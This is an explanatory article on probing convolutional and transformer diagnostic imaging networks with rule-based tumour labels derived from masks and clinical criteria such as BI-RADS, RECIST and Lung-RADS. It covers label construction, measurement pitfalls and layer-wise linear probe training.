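# Probing convolutional and transformer networks in diagnostic imaging with expert rules about tumours

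## What does it mean to probe a diagnostic network with expert rules?

Probing tests which properties of an image can be predicted from the numbers inside a neural network. In diagnostic imaging, researchers use it to check whether a network that classifies tumours also encodes the properties clinicians use, such as a tumour's size or the shape of its edge.

Suppose a network gives a mammogram a malignancy score of 0.93. A radiologist looking at the same image sees a mass about 24 mm across with an irregular outline, and wants to know whether the size or the outline affected the score. The score alone cannot show this, because a network could produce it by tracking the outline, by responding to bright tissue, or by picking up some quirk of the scanner that happened to correlate with cancer in the training images.

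Radiologists have already written down much of what they look for. Mammography, for example, has a standard reporting vocabulary, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information* (2025) explains that the category a lesion receives depends on its shape, margins and density. An expert rule states one such criterion explicitly enough for a computer to apply it, such as "longest diameter above 20 mm". Given images in which someone has marked the tumour's pixels (the mask), the rule assigns each image a value, called its rule-based label. An experiment can then test whether a simple model can recover those labels from the numbers inside the network.

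### From pixels to activations

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image in small neighbourhoods. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018), an introduction for radiologists, describes the basic operation. The network slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel and typically 3 × 3, across the image. At each position it multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map. One kernel may give large values along horizontal edges and another along outlines. The network learns these weights during training. A convolution layer applies many kernels to produce a stack of feature maps, usually with negative values set to zero. Pooling layers between the convolution layers shrink the maps. The most common kind keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the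 width and height. After several rounds of convolution and pooling, fully connected layers turn the last maps into a score for each diagnosis.

Each value in a feature map depends on a limited area of the original image, called its receptive field, which grows with depth. After one 3 × 3 convolution the receptive field is 3 × 3 pixels, after two it is 5 × 5, and after a 2 × 2 pooling step and a third convolution it is 10 × 10. If a mass spans 200 pixels, no single value at that depth can depend on both of its edges. But the average of a whole feature map can still rise with the mass's area, so information about size may be available in earlier layers than the receptive field alone would suggest.

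Vision transformers lack this restriction. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into small squares and turned each square into a vector, the patch token. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 squares of 16 × 16, and in the smallest of their three models each token holds 768 numbers. The network adds a position code to every patch token and puts one extra vector, the CLS token, at the front of the sequence. All 197 vectors then pass through 12 blocks, each with two steps:

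- Self-attention computes, for each token, a set of weights over all the tokens in the sequence, and adds the correspondingly weighted mixture of their contents to that token's vector.
- A small two-layer network then processes each token separately and again adds its result to what was there before.

From the first block on, a token at one edge of the mass can therefore take up information from the opposite edge. At the end, the classifier uses only the CLS token. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this token as holding global information about the input "heuristically". The word is apt because the design makes it useful for the CLS token to summarise the image but does not guarantee that the summary includes tumour size. Size could also be encoded in the patch tokens, so anyone who probes a transformer has to choose which tokens to use.

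This freedom means that transformers need more training data than CNNs. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs, without strong regularisation, their accuracy was a few percentage points below that of comparable CNNs. The transformers matched or beat the CNNs when the training set grew to between 14 million and 300 million images. Medical collections are rarely that large, so the usual remedy is transfer learning, which Prinzi, Currieri and colleagues (2024) describe for radiologists in *Shallow and deep learning classifiers in medical image analysis*. It takes a network that has already learned from a large collection and retrains all of it, or just its final layers, on the small one. A foundation model is such a network, pretrained on a large general collection and reused for many tasks. Comparing a CNN with a transformer therefore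 often means comparing two training histories too.

Probing works in the same way on both designs. A layer is one stage of the computation (in practice often a whole block), and its activation is the set of numbers it outputs for a given image. These numbers form a stack of feature maps in a CNN and a list of token vectors in a transformer. The last block of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, outputs 2,048 maps of 7 × 7, or about 100,000 numbers per image, and no one can read a tumour's diameter from them by eye.

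### What a probe does

A probe is a small model that does this reading. Researchers freeze a trained diagnostic network, keeping all its weights fixed. They run a few hundred or a few thousand labelled images through it, save the activations of one layer, and train the probe to predict the rule-based label from those activations. The probe is often just a weighted sum with a threshold. They then test it on images from patients who were not in its training data. If it gets "above 20 mm" right much more often than a sensible baseline does, the layer carries information about the mass's size in a form that a simple model can use. They repeat this for the other layers.

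The network has to stay frozen because training the probe might otherwise create the feature that the researchers are looking for. The probe has to be small for a similar reason. A large one might compute the diameter itself from activations that are still close to raw pixels.

### Why a heatmap does not answer the radiologist

The more familiar way to explain a diagnosis is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the regions of the image that most influenced the output. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, found that most interpretability studies in the field used such methods, mainly because they are easy to apply to an existing network. Some methods cover part of the image and record how far the output score drops. Grad-CAM, which is very common in radiology, instead weights the last convolutional feature maps by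 how strongly the score responds to them.

A heatmap shows location, but the size, outline and density of a mass all occupy largely the same place, so a bright patch over the mass is compatible with any of them. *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information* used Grad-CAM maps to check whether its model took shape, margins and density into account. Such maps can show that the lesion mattered, but not which of the three properties did. In the older *Breast Mass Classification from Mammograms using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), saliency maps lit up along the edges of masses, which the researchers took as attention to a strong diagnostic criterion. A bright edge could equally reflect the contrast between mass and background, or the length of the boundary, which grows with size.

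In *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024) treat localizability and physical attribution as separate goals. Localizability means showing where the features behind a prediction are, which saliency maps can help with. Physical attribution means tying those features to a real quantity or clinical concept, and for this they suggest concept-based methods. They want both for breast cancer detection, because BI-RADS already supplies a list of features that clinicians understand.

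Heatmaps are most useful for catching a network that relies on the wrong part of the image. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021) reports that two comparison models for classifying mass margins used image regions entirely outside the lesion, which is a good reason not to deploy them. However, heatmaps are unreliable even for showing location. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight common techniques on two chest X-ray datasets for localisation, repeatability, reproducibility and whether the map changes when the network's weights are randomised. Every technique failed at least one test.

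In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) examined saliency maps from three CNNs on 1,345 mammogram views with cancer. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of views of non-dense breasts but only 44% of views of dense ones. About half of that gap came from differences in the cases, mainly the larger share of calcifications in dense breasts. The classifiers also relied less on the lesion itself in dense breasts, so a map that misses the cancer may still correctly show what the classifier used. Jaheen also points out that a map can mark the lesion while the classifier relies on something else.

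People also misread heatmaps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to find out whether each one depended on the object or the caption. When 50 people used saliency maps to rate how important the object and the caption were to a network, they were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Using a heatmap to tell whether a network depends on the size of a mass or its outline would be harder still, because these occupy the same part of the image, unlike the object and the caption.

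### Decodability, depth and dependence

The radiologist asked three questions in one, and they need different evidence: whether the size of the mass can be decoded from the network, at which layer it can be decoded, and whether the diagnosis depends on it.

A feature is decodable if a stated kind of probe can predict it on unseen patients better than stated baselines. This is a fairly modest claim, because a larger mass changes more pixels, and almost any summary of the image will keep some trace of that, whether or not the network uses it. Comparing probes across layers shows how decodability varies with depth. The results are usually plotted as a layer curve, which shows probe score against layer depth. The curve might show that diameter is easy to predict halfway through the network and harder near the end.

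Neither result shows that the malignancy score depends on size. A probe could predict diameter almost perfectly at layer 8 even if the score depended only on brightness. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of methods for studying the internals of networks, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) make the general point that finding information in a layer does not explain how the model uses it to produce an output. To learn whether the score depends on size, researchers have to examine the score itself, for example by shifting the activation in the direction that represents "larger" and measuring how much the score changes.

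### Where the method came from

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared it to a thermometer that one can insert at many places at once. In one experiment, they attached probes to ResNet-50 and had each predict the ImageNet category of a photograph. The error fell at nearly every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

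Alain and Bengio explain this by saying that depth makes information easier to use, since a later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layers before it. They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the picture file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person who needs to run from the lion can only use the photograph. A probe score therefore measures how accessible a feature is to a simple model, rather than whether the information is present at all. Alain and Bengio probed for the categories that the network had learned to predict, and noted that any other set of labels could be used.

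Kim and colleagues probed networks with concepts that the user chooses. They collected images that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random images, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the network's activations. They used the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept vector and measured how the network's output changed along it. One test used a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, on a five-point scale. They compared the concepts that influenced its grades with the signs that doctors use. The two agreed for the most severe grade, but for the mildest, the network was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This was consistent with its errors, since it often graded mild cases as moderate.

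Many clinical criteria are matters of degree, so a classifier that detects presence or absence suits them less well than it suits stripes. Every cell nucleus has an area, for example, and pathologists using the Nottingham system to grade breast cancer give higher grades to larger nuclei. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) therefore replaced the classifier with a linear regression that predicts the measurement from the activations. They took their measurements from existing outlines of nuclei in 300 patches of breast tissue and applied the method to a CNN that separates tumour from normal tissue. This is very close to probing with mask-derived rules, but at the scale of cells instead of whole tumours.

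Labelling takes the most effort in all these methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes this trade-off in current pathology research, where someone has to curate labels for every concept so that clinicians get explanations they can check directly. Expert rules reduce this work wherever masks already exist, because one outline of a tumour yields its diameter, area and several measures of shape without another reading by a radiologist.

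## How does a rule about tumour size or shape become a label?

To turn an expert rule into a label, a radiologist or a segmentation program first draws a mask of the tumour. Software then measures the mask, using the pixel spacing stored with the scan to convert pixels to millimetres. Finally, the researchers compare the measurement with a threshold, and the result, usually 1 or 0, is the image's rule-based label.

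Each step involves choices that can change the label. For example, under the rule "diameter above 20 mm", an elliptical mass 24 mm long and 16 mm wide counts as large if the rule uses the longest diameter. But many programs also report the equivalent diameter, the diameter of a circle with the same area. The ellipse has an area of π × 12 × 8, or about 302 mm², so its equivalent diameter is 19.6 mm, and the same mass with the same mask counts as small.

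### What the clinical documents specify

Clinical documents settle some of these choices, but not all in the same way. Oncologists running drug trials use the Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumours (RECIST) to decide whether tumours have shrunk or grown. *RECIST 1.1 guidelines for solid tumors*, published by the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC), defines size as the longest diameter, except in lymph nodes, where it is the short axis. *RECIST 1.1* (Schwartz, Litière and colleagues, 2016), a set of clarifications from the committee behind the criteria, adds that readers of CT scans should measure in the axial plane (the horizontal cross-section of the body) even if the tumour is longer in another plane. The aim is consistency between scans and hospitals. A tumour that is 24 mm long in the head-to-foot direction may therefore be recorded as 16 mm.

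For lung cancer screening, *Lung-RADS 2022* (2022), from the American College of Radiology (ACR), instead defines a nodule's size as the mean of its long and short axes. For the ellipse, the mean is exactly 20.0 mm, so the label depends on whether the rule reads "above 20 mm" or "at least 20 mm". A solid nodule on a first scan falls into category 2 (benign) below 6 mm, category 3 from 6 mm, category 4A from 8 mm and category 4B from 15 mm.

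The document also gives these thresholds as volumes of 113, 268 and 1,767 mm³, which are the volumes of spheres with diameters of 6, 8 and 15 mm. Few nodules are perfect spheres. An ellipsoid of 10 × 6 × 6 mm, for example, has a mean diameter of 8.0 mm, which puts it in category 4A, but its volume of 188 mm³ puts it in category 3.

BI-RADS, the reporting vocabulary for breast imaging, mostly uses words instead of numbers. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) defines four mass shapes. An oval mass is elliptical, a round one is spherical or circular, a lobulated one has one or more indentations, and an irregular one is none of these and has protrusions with acute angles. The form gives no numerical cutoff between oval and round. ACR's *BI RADS Summary Form MRI* is slightly more specific, describing a round mass as similar in diameter along all three axes, but a computer can't apply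 "similar" without a number.

Orientation is easier to compute. In ACR's *Ultrasound Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), a mass is parallel if its horizontal dimension exceeds its front-to-back dimension in all ultrasound views, and non-parallel if the front-to-back dimension is equal or greater in any view. If the researchers take these dimensions from the box around the mask, the ellipse is parallel when it lies flat, but when tilted by 45 degrees it measures 20.4 mm both ways and becomes non-parallel. Because a parallel mass must meet the condition in every view, a single image can show that a mass is non-parallel but not that it is parallel, and many public datasets have only one image per mass.

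The same word can also stand for different rules. On a mammogram, a circumscribed margin must be sharp along at least 75% of the outline, whereas on ultrasound the entire margin must be sharp. A mass with a sharp edge along 80% of its outline is therefore circumscribed on a mammogram but not on ultrasound. On the mammogram it could arguably also count as indistinct, because that definition covers masses with any poorly demarcated portion. Radiologists filling in the form must choose the term that best describes the dominant feature, but a program needs an explicit rule for choosing between the two terms.

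These vocabularies also change. ACR (2025) brings back "lobulated" as a shape, so a mass recorded as oval under the 2013 edition might be lobulated today. It also removes "microlobulated" as a mammographic margin, which radiologists should now describe as indistinct, but keeps it for ultrasound, with ripples of 2–3 mm. Researchers who have masks can apply a new rule in minutes, but those who have only recorded descriptors need someone to read the images again.

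Even the extent of a tumour is partly a matter of definition. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) explains that the 2025 version adds the "echogenic rind", a thick bright band around some masses on ultrasound, which radiologists should include when they measure size. A mass with a dark centre 16 mm across and a 3 mm rind all round therefore measures 22 mm, and a mask drawn around the centre alone would give the wrong label under a 20 mm rule.

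### From mask to measurement

The table defines the most common measurements and gives their values for the ellipse. *A* is the area of the mask, *P* its perimeter, *V* the volume of a three-dimensional mask and *S* its surface area.

| Measurement | Definition | Value for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest diameter | Greatest distance between two points on the outline | 24 mm |
| Equivalent diameter | √(4*A*/π) | 19.6 mm |
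| Aspect ratio | Length divided by width | 1.5 |
| Solidity | *A* divided by the area inside a rubber band stretched around the outline | 1.00 |
| Circularity | 4π*A*/*P*² | 0.94 |
| Sphericity | (36π*V*²)^(1/3)/*S* | 0.97, for an ellipsoid of 24 × 16 × 16 mm |

Circularity compares the area with the perimeter and equals 1 for a perfect circle. The ellipse has a perimeter of about 63.5 mm, so its circularity is 0.94. A second mass with the same area but a jagged outline 1.5 times as long would have the same equivalent diameter, 19.6 mm. Its circularity would be lower by a factor of 2.25, at 0.42, because the formula divides by the square of the perimeter.

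A long, thin mass can have low circularity even if its edge is smooth. For example, a smooth ellipse about 5.4 times as long as it is wide also has a circularity of 0.42. Solidity distinguishes this shape from a jagged one, because it stays at 1 for any smooth ellipse and drops when the outline has indentations or spikes. A rule for "irregular" that uses circularity alone would mix irregular masses with long, thin ones.

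The names and units of measurements can also mislead. *Radiomic Features*, the reference page for the popular open-source measurement package PyRadiomics, defines elongation as the second-longest axis divided by the longest. The ellipse scores 0.67 and a circle scores 1, so a higher "elongation" means a less elongated tumour. The package calculates "major axis length" from how widely the voxels spread around their centre, which gives 21.5 mm for a solid ellipsoid 24 mm long. *Enrichment of the NLST and NSCLC-Radiomics computed tomography collections with AI-derived annotations* (2023) supplies standardised shape features for two public collections of lung scans, but its coding table lists elongation in millimetres although it is a ratio.

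A measurement still needs a threshold before it can be used as a label for a clinical term. *Radiological and Biological Dictionary of Radiomics Features* (Gorji, Sanati and colleagues, 2025) links 56 computed features to BI-RADS terms for breast MRI, and eight specialists reviewed the links. High sphericity, for example, corresponds to a round or oval shape, and a high ratio of surface area to volume corresponds to an irregular one. The dictionary gives the direction of each link but no threshold, so anyone who uses it to make labels has to choose the thresholds.

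Surface-to-volume ratio is also a flawed measure of irregularity because it depends on size, as noted in PyRadiomics. For a sphere, the ratio equals 6 divided by the diameter. A sphere 6 mm across therefore has a ratio of 1 per mm, four times that of a sphere 24 mm across. A label based on this ratio would mark many small round tumours as irregular.

### Why shape depends on the pixels

Perimeter is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because the edge of a mask is made of pixel-sized steps. The obvious method, adding up the outer sides of the border pixels, overestimates it. For the ellipse, the horizontal steps add up to twice its length and the vertical steps to twice its width, which gives 80 mm instead of 63.5 mm. Smaller pixels do not help, because the steps become more numerous as they shrink. With this perimeter, the circularity of the smooth ellipse is 0.59.

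Software packages therefore estimate the perimeter in other ways. Juan (2014), in a reply on a Python mailing list, quoted the method in the image-analysis library scikit-image, which approximates the outline by a line through the centres of the border pixels. That line runs about half a pixel inside the true edge, so for a disc 10 pixels wide it has a diameter of only 9 pixels. If the steps in the outline are ignored, the disc's circularity comes out at 1.23, which is impossible for a real shape. For a disc 100 pixels wide it is 1.02. PyRadiomics avoids this shift by placing the outline halfway between pixels inside the mask and pixels outside it. scikit-image also offers a second estimator, the Crofton perimeter, which counts how often straight lines cross the outline.

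So two lesions with the same shape can receive different circularities because one is larger. Pixel size can add to the difference, because a notch 1 mm deep is easy to see in a mask with small pixels but may vanish in one with large pixels. *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network for Lung Nodule Malignancy* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2018) used LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans with pixel sizes from 0.46 to 0.98 mm. A 6 mm nodule is 13 pixels wide at the smallest pixel size and 6 pixels wide at the largest. Resampling every scan to the same pixel size removes much of the difference between scanners, but a small nodule will still have fewer pixels along its edge than a large one. A shape label can therefore carry information about size, which matters when interpreting probe scores.

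Three-dimensional measures have the same problem. *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (2016), a reference manual for computing such features, includes benchmark values for checking software. For one test scan, the correct sphericity is 0.683 under one processing configuration and 0.722 or 0.723 under four others. The permitted error is at most 0.003, so the gap comes from the processing, not faulty software. A rule that calls a tumour round if its sphericity is above 0.70 would label this tumour differently depending on the configuration.

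### Errors in the mask

All of these measurements depend on an accurate mask. If a radiologist draws the outline of the ellipse half a millimetre too far out, about the width of one pixel in a high-resolution CT scan, the equivalent diameter rises from 19.6 to 20.6 mm and the label changes from small to large.

Automatic masks can be much less accurate. In *CIRDataset*, Choi, Dahiya and Nadeem (2022) compared three segmentation networks on lung nodules using the Jaccard index, which is the volume two masks share divided by the volume they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. U-Net, the best known of the three, scored 0.775 on its training nodules but 0.537 on the validation set. If a mask with an index of 0.537 lay entirely inside the true nodule, it would contain 54% of the volume, and a 20 mm nodule would measure about 16 mm. This is close to the worst case for size, because masks usually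 miss some of the nodule and include some tissue outside it, and these errors partly cancel.

Segmentation errors affect shape labels more than size labels. U-Net's validation score was 0.203 on the spikes that protrude from a nodule's surface. Choi and colleagues explain that most segmentation networks smooth such spikes away, and the one method they found that preserves them, Voxel2Mesh, scored 0.476. Smoothing is worse for labels than random error because it always makes spiculated nodules look rounder, so more data will not average it out.

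To deal with this in their own labels, they had a program turn the masks of 956 nodules into surfaces and map each surface onto a sphere. Spikes shrink in this mapping, so the program could find them and sort them into sharp ones (spiculation), curved ones (lobulation) and others. An expert then checked the results. This takes far less time than marking every spike by hand on a stack of slices, and it still catches some of the program's mistakes.

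Some studies use no tumour outlines. *AI-Enhanced Virtual Biopsies for Brain Tumor Diagnosis in Low Resource Settings* (Ehsan, 2025) separated each MRI image into bright and dark pixels with an automatic threshold, kept the largest connected region as the tumour mask, and computed its area and solidity. Ehsan warns that this can fail on low-contrast scans. The dataset also includes images of patients without a tumour, and any "tumour area" computed for those must be the area of something else. It is therefore unsuitable as a label for tumour size, even though a probe might predict it very well.

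Under RECIST, a tumour has progressed only if the sum of diameters has grown by at least 20% and also by at least 5 mm. The 5 mm minimum increase is there because a change of a few millimetres in a very small tumour may be within the range of measurement error, according to ecancer's *Revision of guidelines for measuring tumour size and progression*. Schwartz and colleagues explain that when a lesion is visible but too small to measure reliably, the radiologist may record its size as 5 mm by default. If trial records are reused as labels, some of the 5 mm sizes will therefore be placeholders.

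### Radiologists' ratings as labels

Labels can also come from radiologists' ratings instead of measurements of a mask. In LIDC-IDRI, up to four radiologists outlined each nodule of 3 mm or more and rated its likelihood of malignancy and eight other attributes: subtlety, internal structure, calcification, sphericity, margin, lobulation, spiculation and texture. Most scales run from 1 to 5, but calcification has six categories.

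Ratings can describe features that a mask leaves out. A mask always has a sharp edge, so it doesn't record whether the tumour's margin is well defined or blurred. To compute a margin label, a program would have to go back to the image and measure how quickly the brightness changes across the border. Computing labels for texture and calcification would also require the image, but a mask is enough for size, orientation and overall shape.

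The disadvantage of ratings is that they depend on who gives them. Shen and colleagues left out spiculation and lobulation because the archive that hosts the collection had reported inconsistent annotations in an unknown subset of cases. They also left out internal structure because nearly every nodule was rated "soft tissue". For sphericity, margin, subtlety and texture, they averaged the radiologists' scores and set the threshold at 4. This split the sphericity annotations fairly evenly, with 2,304 in the lower group and 1,948 in the higher, but split the texture annotations very unevenly, with 88% labelled "solid".

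Averaging hides disagreement and can produce a label that most readers' ratings contradict. If three radiologists rate a nodule's margin 4 and the fourth rates it 3, the average is 3.75. A rule that counts any score below 4 as "poorly defined" would give the nodule that label, although three of the four readers placed it on the sharp side and a majority vote would give the opposite label.

Measured and rated labels can also disagree even when they have the same name. On the LIDC-IDRI scale for sphericity, 1 means linear, 3 ovoid and 5 round. A radiologist would probably give an ellipsoid of 24 × 16 × 16 mm a 3, which puts it in the less round group. Its computed sphericity is 0.97 out of 1, so almost any threshold on the computed value would label it round. A study that reports a probe for "sphericity" has to state whether its labels were rated or computed.

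The malignancy ratings in LIDC-IDRI are radiologists' judgements of how suspicious a nodule looked, and most of the nodules have no confirmed diagnosis. A network trained on these ratings learns to predict the opinion of radiologists, who may have relied on size and spiculation.

### What happens to size when images are rescaled

Most networks accept images of one fixed size, such as 224 × 224 pixels, so researchers have to crop and rescale. If they crop tightly around each tumour and enlarge the crop to that size, a 10 mm mass and a 40 mm mass both fill the frame. The label still gives the original size in millimetres, but the image no longer shows it directly. Some clues may remain, such as the extra blur in an enlarged small mass, and a probe that predicts size from these images may be using that blur.

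Tight crops can also distort shape. If the software stretches a 24 × 16 mm crop into a square, the elliptical tumour inside becomes a circle. Its aspect ratio changes from 1.5 to 1 and its circularity from 0.94 to 1, but the labels computed from the original mask stay the same.

Cropping a fixed number of millimetres solves this. Shen and colleagues cut a 40 mm cube around every nodule, large enough for the largest in their set, which measured 30 mm, and rescaled all the cubes in the same way. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Integration of Radiomics and Tumor Biomarkers in Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, resampled their scans to 1 mm per pixel, took crops of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them to 224 × 224. Each millimetre then spans seven pixels in every image, so larger nodules appear larger in the network's input.

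A rule in millimetres cannot be applied when the pixel spacing is missing. Ehsan's images came from a public collection without acquisition details, and all were resized to 224 × 224, so 900 pixels may cover a different area in square millimetres from one image to the next. Shrinking a whole scan to fit the network also causes a problem for transformers, because a small lesion can end up smaller than a single patch.

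### Binary and continuous labels

The last choice is whether to apply the threshold. A binary label such as "at least 15 mm" matches a clinical decision, and a probe's score on it is easy to explain to a radiologist. But a clinical threshold may divide a dataset very unevenly. Lung-RADS places solid nodules of 15 mm or more in category 4B, which covers only about 2% of people screened, so a 15 mm rule would produce very few positive examples in a typical screening population.

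Small measurement errors near the threshold can also change a binary label. With a 20 mm threshold, nodules of 19.6 and 20.6 mm get opposite labels, even though the difference may come entirely from how someone drew the mask, while nodules of 21 and 60 mm get the same label. Some researchers drop the cases near the middle. For malignancy, Brocki and Chung discarded every nodule with a median rating of 3, which left 854. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the hardest cases from the test.

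A continuous label is the measurement itself, such as the area of cell nuclei that Graziani and colleagues used. An error of 1 mm in the mask then stays an error of 1 mm in the label. Ratings can also be kept continuous. Brocki and Chung trained a network to predict the nodule's diameter and the radiologists' average scores for seven of the LIDC-IDRI attributes, without splitting the values into two groups. Averaging the scores assumes that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5.

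The choice of scale matters for continuous labels but mostly not for binary ones. For spherical tumours, "diameter above 20 mm" and "volume above 4,189 mm³" give the same binary labels. Diameter and volume are different continuous labels, however, because doubling the diameter multiplies the volume by eight. If a layer's activations rise in proportion to a tumour's area, a probe that computes a weighted sum of them can predict the area almost perfectly but will make systematic errors on diameter and volume.

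## How is a probe trained and scored at each layer?

The steps for probing a diagnostic network layer by layer are the same for a CNN and a transformer:

1. Freeze the diagnostic network.
2. Run every labelled image through it and save the activations of every layer.
3. Reduce each layer's activations to one vector per image.
4. Divide the patients into training, validation and test sets, keeping all images of a patient in the same set.
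5. For each layer, fit a probe on the training patients with a penalty on large weights (regularisation), which limits how closely the probe can fit noise.
6. Choose the strength of the penalty for each layer by the score on the validation patients.
7. Score the chosen probe once on the test patients.
8. Plot the test scores against depth to get the layer curve.

The data has to be split by patient because images of the same patient resemble each other. Two mammogram views of one mass show the same breast and have the same size label. If one view is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the breast. Ideally, the diagnostic network should not have been trained on images of the test patients either, because it may have memorised some of its training images.

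In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure for the last layer of several networks. They rescaled each activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, calculating both from the training images only. They then compared four penalty strengths using five-fold cross-validation instead of a fixed validation set. This method fits the probe on four fifths of the training images, scores it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been used for scoring. Finally, they refitted the probe with the best penalty strength on all the training images and tested it once.

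Step 2 does not define a layer. Researchers usually probe a transformer at the output of each block, but a block contains several operations, each with its own output. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, probed eight places in each block of 15 vision models on 18 image datasets, none of them about tumours. In 65% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, the best place to probe was inside the block's small two-layer network, just after its first layer. The block output was best in 6%. Part of this advantage may come from vector length, because in the standard transformer described in *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), the vector inside the small network is four times as long as the block output, which gives the probe four times as many weights.

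### Reducing a layer to one vector

The choice in step 3 can decide whether a probe finds tumour size at all.

| Method | What the vector keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening (CNN) | Every value at every position | Nothing, but the probe has to learn each position separately |
| Average pooling (CNN) | The overall strength of each feature map | Position, and the difference between a weak, wide response and a strong, small one |
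| Maximum pooling (CNN) | The strongest response in each map | Position, and how far the response extends |
| CLS token (transformer) | Whatever the network has gathered there | Anything it has left in the patch tokens |
| Averaged patch tokens (transformer) | The average content of the image | Position, and most of the signal from a small lesion |
| Averaged tokens inside the lesion (transformer) | The content of the lesion | The surroundings, and the number of tokens the lesion covers |

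Suppose a 7 × 7 feature map has the value 1 wherever there is tumour and 0 elsewhere. A small tumour covers 4 of the 49 positions and a large one covers 16. Average pooling gives 0.08 for the small tumour and 0.33 for the large one, so a probe can tell them apart, whereas maximum pooling gives 1 for both.

Flattening lists all the values in one vector. The probe then has a separate weight for each position, so what it learns from tumours on the left of the image helps little with tumours on the right. Graziani (2021), in *Interpretability of Deep Learning for Medical Image Classification*, adds that flattening removes the information about which positions are neighbours.

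In *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) compared the three CNN methods on 300 patches of breast tissue, using the area of the cell nuclei as the label. They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. At one late layer (res4a), maximum pooling scored 0.60, flattening 0.47 and average pooling 0.32. At an early layer (res2a), flattening scored 0.32 and both kinds of pooling scored 0.

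Maximum pooling did better here than the tumour example would suggest, possibly because each patch contains many nuclei, so the average of a feature map depends on their number as well as their size. In a second experiment, on images of the retina, average pooling beat maximum pooling at an early layer for all six measurements of the blood vessels. Since neither method is always better, researchers can use the validation patients to choose between them, as they do to choose the penalty strength.

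The main problem with averaging a transformer's patch tokens is that it dilutes the signal from small lesions. A lesion that covers 2 of 196 patch tokens contributes about 1% of their average. Muthyala and colleagues showed this by blurring or texturing tiny areas of clean chest X-rays and training probes to tell the altered images from the originals. Many probes trained on the CLS token did no better than guessing, and averaging all the patch tokens did not help with the smallest changes. Averaging only the tokens over the altered area made the probes almost perfect in every case where the CLS token had failed. Some transformers have no CLS token, so Odonnat and colleagues averaged the patch tokens in all their models to keep the comparison consistent.

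Using only the tokens inside the lesion requires a mask, which rule-based labelling already supplies. But averaging these tokens is poorly suited to size labels, because 4 tokens can have the same average as 40, so the result may not reflect the lesion's size. If the tokens are summed, the total grows with their number, so the probe could get the size from the mask even if the network had not encoded it. When Muthyala and colleagues probed for real lesions, they compared each one with a random region of the same area, so that the probe could not identify the lesion by area alone.

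### Two standard probes

For a binary label, the usual probe is logistic regression. It has a weight for each entry of the activation vector *a*, and a constant *b*. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products (the dot product *w*·*a*), adds *b*, and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*))

Suppose a layer outputs only three numbers, and the fitted probe for "above 20 mm" has weights (1.6, 0, 1.2) and constant −1.2. For an image with activations (1, 2, 0.5), the sum is 1.6 + 0 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 1.0, so the probe's probability that the tumour is above 20 mm is 0.73.

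Training finds the weights that minimise the following quantity, where *y* is the label (1 or 0), *n* is the number of training images and Σ adds up over those images:

−(1/*n*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + *λ*‖*w*‖²

The first part is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The second part is the penalty, where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights and *λ* sets the penalty's strength. Alain and Bengio point out that this kind of problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. A low score at one layer therefore does not come from an unlucky training run, as it might with a larger network. For a label with more than two values, such as the four BI-RADS shapes, the probe has one set of weights per value.

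For a continuous label *c*, such as the diameter in millimetres, the usual probe is ridge regression. It predicts *v*·*a* + *b* directly, without converting the sum into a probability, and its weights *v* minimise the squared errors plus the same kind of penalty:

Σ (*c* − *v*·*a* − *b*)² + *λ*‖*v*‖²

### More numbers than patients

Medical datasets often have a few hundred labelled patients, while a layer may output thousands of numbers per image. A linear probe with more weights than training images can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are randomly shuffled, so its score on those images doesn't show what the layer encodes.

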